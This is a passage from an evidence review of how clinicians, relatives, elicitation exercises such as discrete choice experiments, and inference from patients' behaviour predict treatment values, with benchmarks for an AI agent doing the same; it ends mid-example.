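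Physicians can also judge accurately what patients value on average. Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, asked 131 German physicians to rate 26 features of HIV treatment from 0 to 100 as their patients would. For 19 of the features, the physicians' average rating was within 10 points of the average from an earlier survey of patients. They correctly expected patients to care a great deal about hiding the disease from other people. Their largest error was expecting patients to rate a drug that does not generate resistance at 60, when patients rated it at 90. They also underestimated how much patients cared about keeping other treatments available for later (physicians expected 62, and patients gave it 88).

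Most of these physicians treated at least 50 people with HIV a year, which may be why they did so well. A drug company, Janssen-Cilag, supplied the list of physicians and employed one of the researchers. Even a physician who knows these averages exactly may not know which patient would put up with nausea to keep a future option open.

### Relatives guessing for patients

Researchers usually test surrogates with imagined illnesses. A patient says what treatment they would want in each scenario, and a relative separately predicts the answers. In one typical scenario, the patient has been in a coma and on a breathing machine for months after a major stroke and is unlikely to recover. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

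A systematic review of 16 such studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life. The average includes both scenarios on which nearly all patients agree and scenarios on which they differ, so it does not measure how much surrogates knew about the individual patient. Several studies found physicians to be even less accurate than surrogates, according to the same paper.

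*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review of dementia research, reports similar figures. Across studies that reported percentages, the median accuracy was 71%, and half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from a single study of only 14 pairs (Volandes, 2009). In that study, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who heard only a verbal description. The study is far too small to establish the size of the effect, though it raises the possibility that some relatives know the patient well enough but can't picture the illness.

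Accuracy also depends on the scenario. In a study of 60 pairs by Dening (2016), also in the dementia review, surrogates averaged 51% accuracy for the patient's current health, but 36% for a severe stroke with coma and 30% for cancer. Relatives may do worst on conditions that neither person has experienced, and surrogates often have to decide in those conditions.

Most of this research tests predictions of treatment preferences, not of the values behind them. One exception in Clayton and colleagues' review is a 2009 study by Whitlatch of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their relatives. The relatives generally knew which values were important to the patient, but they significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. If they underestimated all 16 by a similar amount, they might still rank those 16 correctly against each other. But they could go wrong when one of the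 16 conflicts with a value they judged accurately. For example, a relative might know how much a patient dislikes being a burden but underestimate how much she wants to stay in her own home.

The evidence is mixed on whether relatives predict better after talking to the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues report that neither discussing treatment preferences nor letting patients choose their own surrogate improved accuracy. In the dementia review, however, a study of 300 pairs by Sulmasy (1998) found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. Moorman (2008), with 2,750 pairs, found that surrogates were uncertain less often when patients had discussed their preferences, but were not wrong less often. Talking in general terms might make a relative more confident without telling them much about whether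 the patient would want a ventilator or a feeding tube. An agent that had read years of a user's messages might become overconfident in the same way.

### The population rule

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested whether relatives predict better than a rule that ignores who the patient is. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, most of whom regarded permanent loss of the ability to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the chance of recovering those abilities is at least 1%, and doesn't want it if the chance is lower. When a scenario didn't state the chance, the researchers classed the outlook as good or bad from the wording.

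The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. The surrogates' 68% comes from the full review, so it is not comparable with the rule's 78.5%. To test both on the same cases, Shalowitz and colleagues had to drop scenarios that the survey data did not address. They suspect the remaining ones were easier, since many involved familiar matters such as CPR and coma.

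Relatives may have only tied with the rule, despite knowing things it could not account for, such as that a particular patient would want treatment even in a coma, because they misjudged patients with more ordinary views. The clinicians studied by Modes and colleagues had the same trouble. Combining a relative's knowledge with the population's preferences might be more accurate than using either alone, if someone could work out when to trust the relative.

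### Why the guesses go wrong

Shalowitz and colleagues write that they do not know why surrogates are so often inaccurate. Researchers have offered several explanations for relatives' and clinicians' errors, but the evidence for most of them is indirect.

The simplest reason for these errors is that clinicians often don't ask patients about their goals. The patients in the study by Modes and colleagues came from a trial in which some clinicians and patients received patient-specific tips for discussing goals. Clinicians who received the tips reported discussing goals with 90% of their patients, compared with 44% for the other clinicians. The reasons clinicians gave in earlier research were lack of time, lack of training and a belief that patients struggle to accept their prognosis. Even when one member of a hospital team does ask, the rest may not learn the answer. In Boston, nurses and physicians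 agreed about the patient's goal only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.20).

Without an answer from the patient, people may rely on what they would want themselves, which psychologists call projection. Bravo (2017), a study in the dementia review of 235 pairs of patients and surrogates, fits this explanation. Surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient rated the quality of life in an imagined illness differently. For example, a daughter who thinks life after a severe stroke would be unbearable might assume that her father would refuse treatment, even if he expects to find that life tolerable.

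Cancer physicians would misjudge what patients want if they assumed that patients shared their preferences. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies that compared patients' preferences with physicians' own preferences, not with physicians' guesses about what patients want. In discrete choice experiments, patients ranked health benefits and the treatment process higher, while physicians ranked adverse effects higher.

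The differences between patients and physicians could be large. In a Canadian study of rectal cancer included in the review, patients would accept a 20% risk of the tumor growing back locally within five years to avoid an operation that removes the rectum and leaves a permanent colostomy, while physicians would accept only 5%. But patients were not consistently more or less willing than physicians to accept intensive treatment, and in an Australian study of chemotherapy for lung cancer, both groups wanted the same gain in survival before accepting it.

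However, projection does not explain the errors that Modes and colleagues found. If physicians care less than patients about the benefits of treatment and more about its side effects, those who project should underestimate how many patients want to live longer, but the clinicians in the Pacific Northwest overestimated how many do. Mulley and colleagues also cite a study by Ubel (2011) in which physicians recommended different treatments to patients than they would choose for themselves, so they do not simply pass on their own preferences.

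A better explanation for this group may be that care often aims to prolong life unless someone decides otherwise, as Modes and colleagues note. Clinicians who deliver such care all day may assume that patients want it. UCLA's *Many patients with advanced cancer feel their treatment is not aligned* (2025) describes a possible result of this default in a survey of 1,100 seriously ill people. Among patients with advanced cancer who preferred care focused on comfort, 37% felt that their actual care was aimed at prolonging life. The figure was 19% among patients with other serious illnesses, such as heart failure, although the two groups had similar preferences.

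The UCLA survey recorded patients' views of their care but not their clinicians' guesses about what they wanted, so it cannot show whether an oncologist misread a patient or understood her and gave the usual treatment anyway. Anne Walling, the study's senior author, also points out that newer cancer drugs can sometimes both extend life and improve its quality, so a patient taking one may be getting more comfort than she realizes.

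Clinicians also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, since patients like Susan seldom complain. Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors keep misreading patients because they rarely face consequences for it, whereas business executives who misunderstand their customers can go bankrupt. They add that doctors tend to assume it is simple to understand what patients want, and that most wrongly believe they are already good at it. Of the German HIV physicians, 94% rated their own knowledge of patients' preferences as good or very good. Their confidence was partly justified, but it extended to patients' preferences in general, even though they badly misjudged preferences about drug resistance.

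The lack of feedback is a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it directly by telling clinicians after each visit what the patient had answered and checking whether their guesses improved.

### The score an agent should beat

An agent that scores higher than clinicians may still score lower than guessing the same answer for every patient, so it should be compared with whichever of the two scores higher.

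| What someone has to guess | Human accuracy | Accuracy of a fixed guess or rule | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a seriously ill outpatient puts longer life or comfort first | Clinicians, 60% | 78% | Modes and colleagues |
| The main goal of a hospital stay, from seven options | Physicians, about 31% | 47% | Figueroa and colleagues |
| Whether a patient with advanced cancer wants a prognosis | Physicians, 55% | 69% | van der Velden and colleagues |
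| Whether a patient would want life-saving treatment, in the easier scenarios | Relatives, 78.4% | 78.5% | Shalowitz and colleagues |

For a choice between longer life and comfort, an agent tested on patients like those in the first row would need to be right more than 78% of the time. That threshold does not apply to other patients. In the UCLA survey, about 49% preferred care focused on comfort and about 25% preferred care aimed at longer life, so always guessing comfort would be right for only about two thirds of those who chose one or the other. Developers should measure the base rate among the patients their agent will serve and count undecided patients separately.

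The benchmark for predicting whether patients who cannot answer would want life-saving treatment is about 78% accuracy on the easier scenarios. Relatives' 68% accuracy across the full review is a weaker standard, because Shalowitz and colleagues could not apply their population rule to the scenarios they left out. An agent tested on harder cases should be compared with both relatives and a population rule on those same cases.

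For elective surgery, an agent's guesses need to be compared with asking the patient, because the patient can answer. *Predictors of patients’ choices for breast-conserving therapy or mastectomy* followed women with early breast cancer who were medically eligible for either operation. At first, 63% preferred to keep the breast, 24% preferred a mastectomy and 12% were unsure. In the end, 72% chose to keep the breast, so an agent that always guessed this choice would have been right 72% of the time. But 90% chose the operation they had initially preferred, so an agent could have done much better by asking them at the start.

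The strongest predictor of a woman's preference in this study was what she thought her physician preferred. A physician or an AI agent could therefore seem to judge patients' preferences accurately when the patients were adopting the physician's or agent's view. Evaluators should record the patient's preference before the agent recommends anything, so that they don't mistake the agent's influence for accuracy.

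Comparisons between agents and humans should also account for the information each had. Clinicians and relatives guessed from clinic visits, conversations or decades of shared life, and researchers scored their guesses against questionnaire answers. Most AI studies give the model questionnaire answers or practice choices from the same person, which a clinician seldom sees. If a model scores 80% where clinicians score 60%, that information may account for the whole difference. A fairer test of an agent that works from everyday behavior would give it only the user's messages, bookings and purchases, and ask the user's doctor and a close relative to predict the same answers.

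## Asking patients directly with elicitation tools

When a user can answer, an agent can ask which option they prefer. For the women with early breast cancer, the answer was a good guide to the final choice. But it may depend on a false belief, and it is of little use once the options change. If a surgeon proposes a second operation, an agent that knows only that the woman prefers a lumpectomy can't work out what she would want. It also needs to know how she weighs one outcome against another.

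Health economists and developers of decision aids have both created exercises to measure patients' treatment values. The economists mainly want to know what patients want as a group, for example when a regulator weighs a new drug's benefits against its risks. The developers use many of the same exercises, which they call values clarification methods, to help an individual patient with a decision. They hope patients will come away with a clearer idea of what matters to them, whereas the economists would like an exercise to leave people's values unchanged.

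### Ratings, rankings and lists of pros and cons

The easiest exercise is a rating scale, on which the patient moves a slider or circles a number to show how much each outcome matters. But a patient can give every outcome 10 out of 10, and many sensible people would if the outcomes were staying alive, avoiding pain and living at home. Ranking prevents ties by making the patient put the outcomes in order. With a long list, people rank the top and bottom adequately but the middle less reliably, as Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) note in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*.

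Neither exercise measures how much of one outcome a patient would give up for another. A man who ranks "living longer" above "avoiding fatigue" might accept a year of exhaustion for one more month of life, or he might require at least six months. An agent would need to know which is true of him to choose between two drugs.

In a pros-and-cons exercise, the patient writes down or ticks the advantages and disadvantages of each option and marks those that matter. Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013) reviewed 61 exercises in *Clarifying values* and found that 46% used this format, more than any other. Patients who write their own lists can include things that no designer thought of. However, Fagerlin and colleagues cite research from outside health care in which reasoning about pros and cons drew people's attention to whatever was easy to put into words and away from what later satisfied them.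 Most of the decisions in that research were hypothetical or familiar, so it is unclear whether the same happens to someone choosing a cancer treatment.

In multicriteria decision analysis, the patient rates how much each outcome matters, and software combines these weights with how well each option does on each outcome. In an example with invented numbers, the two patients with atrial fibrillation each divide 100 points among three outcomes.

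| Outcome | Her points | His points | Score for warfarin | Score for no blood thinner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding a stroke | 70 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding a serious bleed | 20 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding regular blood tests | 10 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

For her, warfarin scores (70 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.4) + (10 × 0) = 71 and no blood thinner scores 61. For him, warfarin scores 47 and no blood thinner scores 75. Both calculations use the same medical facts and differ only in the weights. The result also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. If the man's real worry were something else, such as having to give up climbing, his scores would not reflect it. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) warn in *Clarifying Values* that exercises with a fixed list may not let patients add their own concerns.

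### Giving up years or risking death

In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years of life they would give up to avoid living with a health problem. If a woman is equally content with ten years of severe fatigue or seven years in full health, a year with severe fatigue is worth 7/10 = 0.7 of a healthy year to her.

In a standard gamble, the patient chooses between living with a health problem for the rest of their life and a gamble that brings either full health, with probability p, or immediate death. The researcher varies p until the patient has no preference between the two. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient who has no preference at p = 0.9 values living with the problem at (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9.

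The same woman could sincerely give both answers, because she might give up three distant years fairly easily but refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of killing her now. Her time trade-off partly reflects how much she cares about the distant future, and her standard gamble partly reflects how much she dislikes risk. An agent that stored either number as "what fatigue means to her" would also be storing some of her attitude toward the distant future or toward risk.

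Both exercises are also demanding for people who are ill, who have to imagine dying early and, in one case, immediately. Decision-aid researchers seem to have tested them less than simpler formats. Witteman and colleagues list only one trial under time trade-off, in which 611 men considering prostate cancer screening did the exercise together with rating scales.

### Discrete choice experiments

Discrete choice experiments are the most common way to quantify health preferences, according to *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments* (Veldwijk, van Til and de Bekker-Grob, 2025). The patient sees two or more invented options, each with a few features such as survival, side effects and time in hospital, and picks one. Then the features change and the patient picks again, usually about ten times. The researcher infers from these choices how important each feature is, so patients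 never have to say.

The inference rests on random utility theory, which the economist Daniel McFadden extended in the late twentieth century. *Location, location, location*, a discrete choice study of Covid vaccination, explains that the theory assumes each option has a "utility" for the person, made up of a part that depends on the option's features and a random part. The random part covers everything the researcher can't see, including lapses of attention.

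Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient's choices fit this equation:

U = 0.1 × (extra months of life) − 1.0 × (severe fatigue)

Severe fatigue counts as 1 if the treatment causes it and 0 if not. Treatment A offers twelve months with severe fatigue, and treatment B offers four months without it:

U<sub>A</sub> = (0.1 × 12) − 1.0 = 0.2

U<sub>B</sub> = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

The logit formula converts these utilities into the probability of choosing B:

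P(B) = e<sup>0.4</sup> / (e<sup>0.2</sup> + e<sup>0.4</sup>) = 1.49 / (1.22 + 1.49) ≈ 55%

Dividing one weight by the other shows that avoiding severe fatigue is worth 1.0 / 0.1 = 10 months of life to this patient. Treatment A offers only eight months more than B, so B is slightly better for her. If A offered fourteen months, the two would be equal.

The 55% depends partly on how consistently the patient applies their values. For a second patient whose weights are both five times larger, avoiding fatigue is still worth ten months, but the utilities become 1.0 and 2.0 and the probability of choosing B rises to 73%. This patient has the same values as the first but applies them more consistently. Economists call this difference "scale." An agent that ignored it might mistake a distracted user's inconsistent choices for weak preferences.

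Averages can also mislead. If half of a group would give up two months to avoid fatigue and the other half would give up eighteen, the average is ten months, which describes nobody. Half would choose A and half would choose B, both quite firmly. Researchers can estimate how much people differ, but a dozen answers are too few to estimate one person's weights precisely. Statistical models often supplement those answers with other respondents' answers, so a "personal" profile from such a model partly describes the group.

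Asking more questions would help, but the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features. *The Design of a Patient-Centered Hierarchal Composite Outcome* describes an experiment for a trial in metastatic bone disease with four features: death, physical function, days at home and cancer recurrence. These gave 81 possible combinations and 3,240 pairs of combinations. The researchers selected 12 choices that would still let them separate the effects of the four features.

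### Adaptive conjoint analysis

Adaptive conjoint analysis reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. If a patient turns down eight extra months with fatigue, avoiding fatigue is worth more than eight months to her, so there is no need to ask about five. The software might offer sixteen months next. If she accepts, the value lies between eight and sixteen months, and each further question halves that range, starting with an offer of twelve.

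In practice, the options differ in several ways at once, and patients usually rate how strongly they prefer one instead of just picking it. In the version Yılmaz and colleagues tested, people compared 12 pairs of unnamed lung cancer treatments and marked their preference on a 9-point scale, from extremely strong for the left treatment to extremely strong for the right. The software kept the two treatments in each pair nearly equal in value to that person.

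Near-equal pairs are informative because the patient's answer is hard to predict, but for the same reason patients answer them least consistently. Under the logit formula, someone who values two options equally picks each half the time, and one careless early answer could send the search in the wrong direction. A designer can guard against this by including overlapping questions, though these use up some of the time saved.

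### Whether the exercises improve decisions

To test a values clarification method, researchers usually give some patients information about their options and others the same information plus the method. The two most important outcomes here are values congruence, which is the match between a patient's stated values and the option they choose, and decisional conflict, which is a questionnaire score for how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported and unclear about their values patients feel.

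Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles describing randomized trials of 43 tools for eliciting patients' values. The tools reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) in the 11 trials that measured this. They also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. About 42% of the trials involved hypothetical decisions, and these strongly influenced the main results, though the effects did not seem to differ between hypothetical and real decisions.

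Multicriteria decision analysis improved congruence more than the other methods. One likely reason is that it shows patients how well each option fits what they said, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the few trials that compared exercises directly, the exercises that showed the fit had somewhat better results, and participants in one trial preferred them. But when Witteman and colleagues compared all the exercises that showed the fit with all those that did not, they found no significant difference.

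This result is also somewhat circular, as Witteman and colleagues partly acknowledge. If software calculates that warfarin suits a woman's ratings, recommends it, and then scores her choice against the same ratings, she can get a perfect score by following the recommendation. A better check would be to measure her values again with a different exercise, or to ask months later whether she regrets the decision. One trial in the review found less regret among people who had done an exercise, but the difference appeared only after a year.

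Yılmaz and colleagues tested adaptive conjoint analysis on 282 Dutch people who had had a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined that they had early lung cancer and could choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. One group only read about the treatments, another also ranked six features of them, and a third did the conjoint analysis, which had 12 comparisons. The conjoint analysis did not make people feel clearer about their values. Average clarity was 81 out of 100 after the comparisons, 85 after ranking and 82 after reading alone, and the differences were not significant. Decisional conflict did not fall either, although it was already so low in the reading group (20 out of 100) that it had little room to fall.

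Yet the odds that a person's choice matched their values were about 2.4 times as high after the comparisons as after reading alone, and 1.9 times as high as after ranking. So people can choose more in line with their values without feeling any clearer about them, and an agent could not rely on users to report whether its questions had helped.

The finding is weak, however. Yılmaz and colleagues devised the congruence measure after collecting the data. They based it on each person's most important feature other than survival, which they identified from the comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others. In every comparison, the treatment on the left represented radiotherapy and the one on the right represented surgery, though neither was named. Someone who kept leaning right was more or less choosing surgery already, so we would expect the resulting "values" to agree with the treatment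 they then chose. The article's text also says the comparisons shifted people's choices toward radiotherapy, but the average scores in its table moved toward surgery.

The comparisons may suit some users better than others. Among participants who thought they were bad with numbers, those who did the comparisons felt less conflict and found the task less taxing than those who only read. The effect was reversed among participants who were confident with numbers. This analysis was also exploratory, but an agent could easily offer a choice of formats.

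### What whole decision aids change

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review on the subject by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those with usual care to make a choice that was both informed and consistent with their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 30% of patients made such a choice under usual care, about 53% would with an aid. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderately certain.

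That figure isn't directly comparable with the much smaller 4 points from a values exercise. Witteman and colleagues compared aids with and without an exercise, so everyone had the facts. The Cochrane reviewers compared whole aids with usual care and counted a choice as a success only if the patient was also informed. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the information. Aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. They also made people feel clearer about their values, by about 8 points out of 100, but made no difference to regret.

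This suggests that an agent may help patients more by explaining the options well than by using a more sophisticated questionnaire. Explaining them needn't take much of the doctor's time, since consultations were about 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used an aid together and were not longer when patients used it beforehand.

Decision aids change some decisions much more than others. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, reports that they improved knowledge but had no significant effect on whether people went for cancer screening. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025), the Swiss trial whose patients Bissmann and colleagues later followed up, found a large effect on resuscitation decisions. According to The Bottom Line's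 *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, 106 hospital doctors in training learned to use a checklist and a decision aid with pictures of CPR and a graph of its outcomes, while another 100 had a session on general communication. Of the 1,370 patients who talked to the first group, 50% chose not to have CPR, compared with 37% of the 1,293 who talked to the second.

Decisional conflict was also lower with the checklist (14.4 against 21.8 out of 100), and patients felt more involved in the decision. They felt slightly more pressure, but the averages were very low in both groups (0.7 against 0.4 out of 10). The listed outcomes include no comparison between each patient's choice and that patient's values. Low decisional conflict doesn't show that the two match, since a person can be comfortable with a choice that doesn't suit them. As with the CPR videos, it is unclear how much of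 the change came from the facts and how much from the pictures.

### Whether stated choices predict real ones

Discrete choice experiments allow a stricter test than most other exercises, because researchers can use the weights to predict what each person will do and then check. They summarize the results as the share of predictions that were correct among people who accepted a treatment or test in real life (sensitivity) and among those who declined (specificity).

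Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies and found that the models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who accepted (sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (specificity). By the published counts, the models were right in 636 of 844 cases (75%), while predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right in 638 (76%).

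*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the review with newer studies. Sensitivity was 89%. Specificity rose to 52%, but it fell to 39% without three of the ten studies, which came from one Dutch team.

The best evidence that the method can work comes from the Dutch team. In *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?*, de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2020) compared 377 people's answers with their flu vaccination records. They report that 91% of individual choices were correctly predicted, but also that 13% of people acted differently from their stated choices. Zhang and colleagues' counts give an accuracy of 87%. Even 87% is far above the base rate of 65%. But flu vaccination may be an unusually easy case because it comes around every year, so many respondents would already have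 known what they usually do.

*Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), from the same team, reports even better results, with accuracies of 94% for flu vaccination and 97% for bowel cancer screening. But *Is Patient Choice Predictable?*, a conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the "real" choice as another survey question that mimicked the real decision. If so, those accuracies measure only how consistent people's survey answers were with each other.

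Zhang and colleagues published the counts needed to compare the models with always guessing the more common choice in each study. The table adds up the individual cases, so larger studies count for more.

| Comparisons included | Discrete choice models | Fixed guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 83% | 77% |
| The 10 that remain without the two mimicked choices | 78% | 77% |
| The 8 that remain without any from the Dutch team | 69% | 74% |
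| The 4 about treatment | 61% | 65% |

The treatment comparisons are the most relevant to this subject and the least encouraging. They cover two treatments for sleep apnea, a short talk with a pharmacist about alcohol, and a lifestyle program for diabetes. None involves trading length of life against comfort. The studies are also small, and the two reviews give quite different counts for the sleep apnea study. In the diabetes study, researchers could check the real choices of only 54 of the 206 people surveyed. The figures are too rough to show that the models predict treatment decisions worse than a fixed guess, but they don't suggest that the models do better.

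Predictions for whole groups have also varied in accuracy. In rural Tanzania, a model predicted that 57% of women would give birth at home, and 61% did. In the Netherlands, a model predicted that 59% of patients with breast cancer would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care. Only 22% did, and most of the others went somewhere nearby.

A survey can capture someone's values correctly and still fail to predict what they do. When de Bekker-Grob and colleagues interviewed people whose vaccination record contradicted their survey answers, the explanations included practical barriers, a lack of planning and the views of people around them. In such cases the survey may be a better guide to a person's values than the medical record, and an agent could help by booking the appointment.

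Other gaps arise because people don't foresee how they will feel. Zhang and colleagues point out that people answer surveys calmly but may make the real decision in pain or fear. Their paper includes a study from Singapore in which models underestimated how many women would choose an epidural during childbirth, and matched only 60% to 71% of individual choices. When a patient's survey answer conflicts with their later decision, it's unclear which an agent should respect.

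An AI model could predict a patient's discrete choice answers almost perfectly and still be no better than a fixed guess at predicting what the patient does.

### Values that take shape during the questions

Patients often may not already have values for these exercises to uncover, though the exercises seem to assume they do. Fagerlin and colleagues describe men with early prostate cancer who listed the features affecting their decision before and after using a decision aid. Almost all of them changed their list within several hours, even though each had already talked to a urologist and a radiation oncologist.

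If people form their values while answering, the form of the questions can influence the result. Witteman and colleagues summarize a trial in which men considered prostate cancer screening using different exercises. Slightly fewer men picked the risk of dying as the most important feature after a discrete choice experiment, while that risk became more important after rating and ranking. Neither exercise changed whether the men intended to be screened. An agent that used only one exercise would have recorded a priority that the exercise had partly created.

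Asking patients about their preferences can also change their choices. In a trial of 894 women with heavy periods, information alone did not affect which treatments they had, but adding an interview about what mattered to them reduced the use of a more invasive treatment. In one of the studies of discrete choice predictions, women answered questions about chlamydia screening shortly before a doctor offered them the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions may have worked partly as a decision aid. If so, the predictions were accurate partly because of the survey, and an agent that had not questioned the women might have predicted their choices less well.

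Other people influence the answers too. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment on prostate cancer treatment that researchers abandoned during testing because doctors and partners affected the men's choices too much to ignore. In another experiment, on childhood vaccination, the views of people close to the mother greatly outweighed the features of the vaccine. A list of side effects and survival times would leave out what drove these decisions. An agent could ask whose opinion matters to the user, but it would then have to decide whether her wish to please a worried husband is one of her values or a pressure on those values.

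Zhang and colleagues note that some experiments had more than ten choices or more than five features per option, but did not predict any better. They suspect that tired respondents take shortcuts, such as looking only at survival. The logit formula would then give pain, fatigue and every other feature a weight near zero, even if the patient cares about them. Discussing future care can also be hard on patients. In a trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, structured discussions improved communication about it but increased distress.

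An agent could spread its questions over several days, asking the user to make two or three comparisons a day, and stop once further answers no longer changed which option fitted best. Repeating a few of the early questions at the end would help it notice answers affected by tiredness and changes of mind.

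## Inferring values from what patients do

Asking patients questions takes up their time, and their answers can depend on how the agent asks. An agent with access to a patient's accounts could instead look through years of prescriptions, appointments and purchases, which reflect real decisions rather than hypothetical ones. But many acts, such as not picking up a warfarin prescription, have several possible explanations.

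### What an agent could observe

| Trace | What the patient might care about | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past treatment choices, such as declining chemotherapy | Avoiding side effects, even at some cost in length of life | A doctor's advice, or a false belief about the treatment |
| Missed doses or uncollected prescriptions | Avoiding a side effect | Forgetting, the price, a closed pharmacy |
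| Canceled visits | Spending less time on medical care | No transport, a shift at work, feeling better |
| Purchases, such as a stair lift | Staying in their own home | A gift for a parent |
| Searches, such as "warfarin brain bleed" | Avoiding a serious bleed | A news story, or a neighbor's illness |
| Messages to family or a chatbot | Almost any value | A bad mood, or a wish not to worry anyone |

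Messages differ from the other traces because they can include the patient's reasons. A patient might write, "I stopped the pills because my gums kept bleeding," giving a reason the agent would otherwise have had to ask for. Evaluators should therefore test an agent with and without access to messages, because a good score with messages may only show that the agent found a sentence in which the patient stated the value.

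Even what the patient did may be uncertain. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected her tablets, but not that she swallowed them. *Enhancing Therapy Adherence*, a review of how well patients follow their treatment, describes tests for drug levels in the body as more accurate than refill records, pill counts or patients' own reports, but invasive and costly. Electronic monitors may offer a more reliable record, though most users presumably don't own one.

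### From behavior to values

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If a shopper could afford either of two products and buys one, economists conclude that the shopper prefers it.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a series of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a score, called a reward, and the software learns to act in ways that increase it. The inverse method starts with the behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. When the behavior is a patient's, the reward stands for the patient's values.

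Suppose that a man with a bad back has had ten appointments for physical therapy and kept three. The inference might go like this:

1. List his options and what they led to. Going meant less pain in the long run but a lost morning. Staying at home meant a free morning and more pain.
2. List the values he might hold. Perhaps he cares more about the pain, or perhaps he cares more about his mornings.
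3. Estimate how he would behave in each case. People tend to choose what they value but don't always manage it, so the model uses probabilities, often from the logit formula familiar from discrete choice experiments. Say that he would keep 80% of appointments if he cared more about the pain and 30% if he cared more about his mornings.
4. Find the values that make his record most likely. The probability of his exact record is 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.0000066 if he cares more about the pain and 0.3<sup>3</sup> × 0.7<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.0022 if he cares more about his mornings.

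The record is about 340 times as likely if he puts his mornings first as it is if he puts pain relief first, but this ratio says little about his values because it doesn't account for whether he can get to the clinic. If he doesn't drive and his daughter can take him only three weeks in ten, he could care most about the pain and still keep only 30% of his appointments. This explanation fits the record exactly as well as a preference for free mornings does, and a hundred more appointments would not distinguish between the two.

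A more cautious version of the method keeps a probability for every candidate set of values instead of picking one. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, developed such a version and found that it could recover preferences accurately even when the behavior satisfied them poorly. It could then recommend better behavior than it had observed, as a patient would want an agent to do. However, any such method needs some assumption about how people's choices depart from their values, and the example of the daughter's car shows what can happen when it is wrong.

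Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to model clinicians' decisions about sepsis and mechanical ventilation. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that the classical form of the method assumes nearly optimal behavior, and that clinicians often violate this assumption because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Even if the assumption held, such a model would recover the clinicians' goals, which may differ from their patients' values.

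*Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* (Erkin, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) tries to infer patients' values from when people with liver disease accept a transplant from a living donor. Patients with a willing donor have some choice about the timing. The researchers assumed that a patient picks the time that gives the most life, counting a day in poor health as less than a full day. They then worked backward to find how much each day must be worth for the patient's timing to be the best choice.

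Erkin and colleagues illustrated the method with a patient who had the transplant earlier than would maximize life expectancy. By their calculation, days after the transplant counted in full and days before it counted for less. This could mean that the patient found life with a failing liver hard to bear, but they allow that the patient may just have wanted the matter settled sooner. *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients* considers patients' attitude to risk as a third explanation for early transplants. An agent would need to know which explanation is right before it used the inferred values for anything else. For example, a patient who hates waiting might also want a quick decision about a hip operation, while one who had found liver failure miserable might be in no hurry.

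### A patient who stops a blood thinner

The problem also arises with a single act. In this invented example, a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, and the agent considers three possible reasons. Before the patient stopped, the agent assigned a probability of 0.3 to fear of bleeding being the patient's main difficulty with the drug, 0.3 to cost and 0.4 to forgetting. A patient who fears bleeding has a 0.6 chance of stopping, and a patient with either of the other difficulties has a 0.5 chance.

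Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of stopping, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

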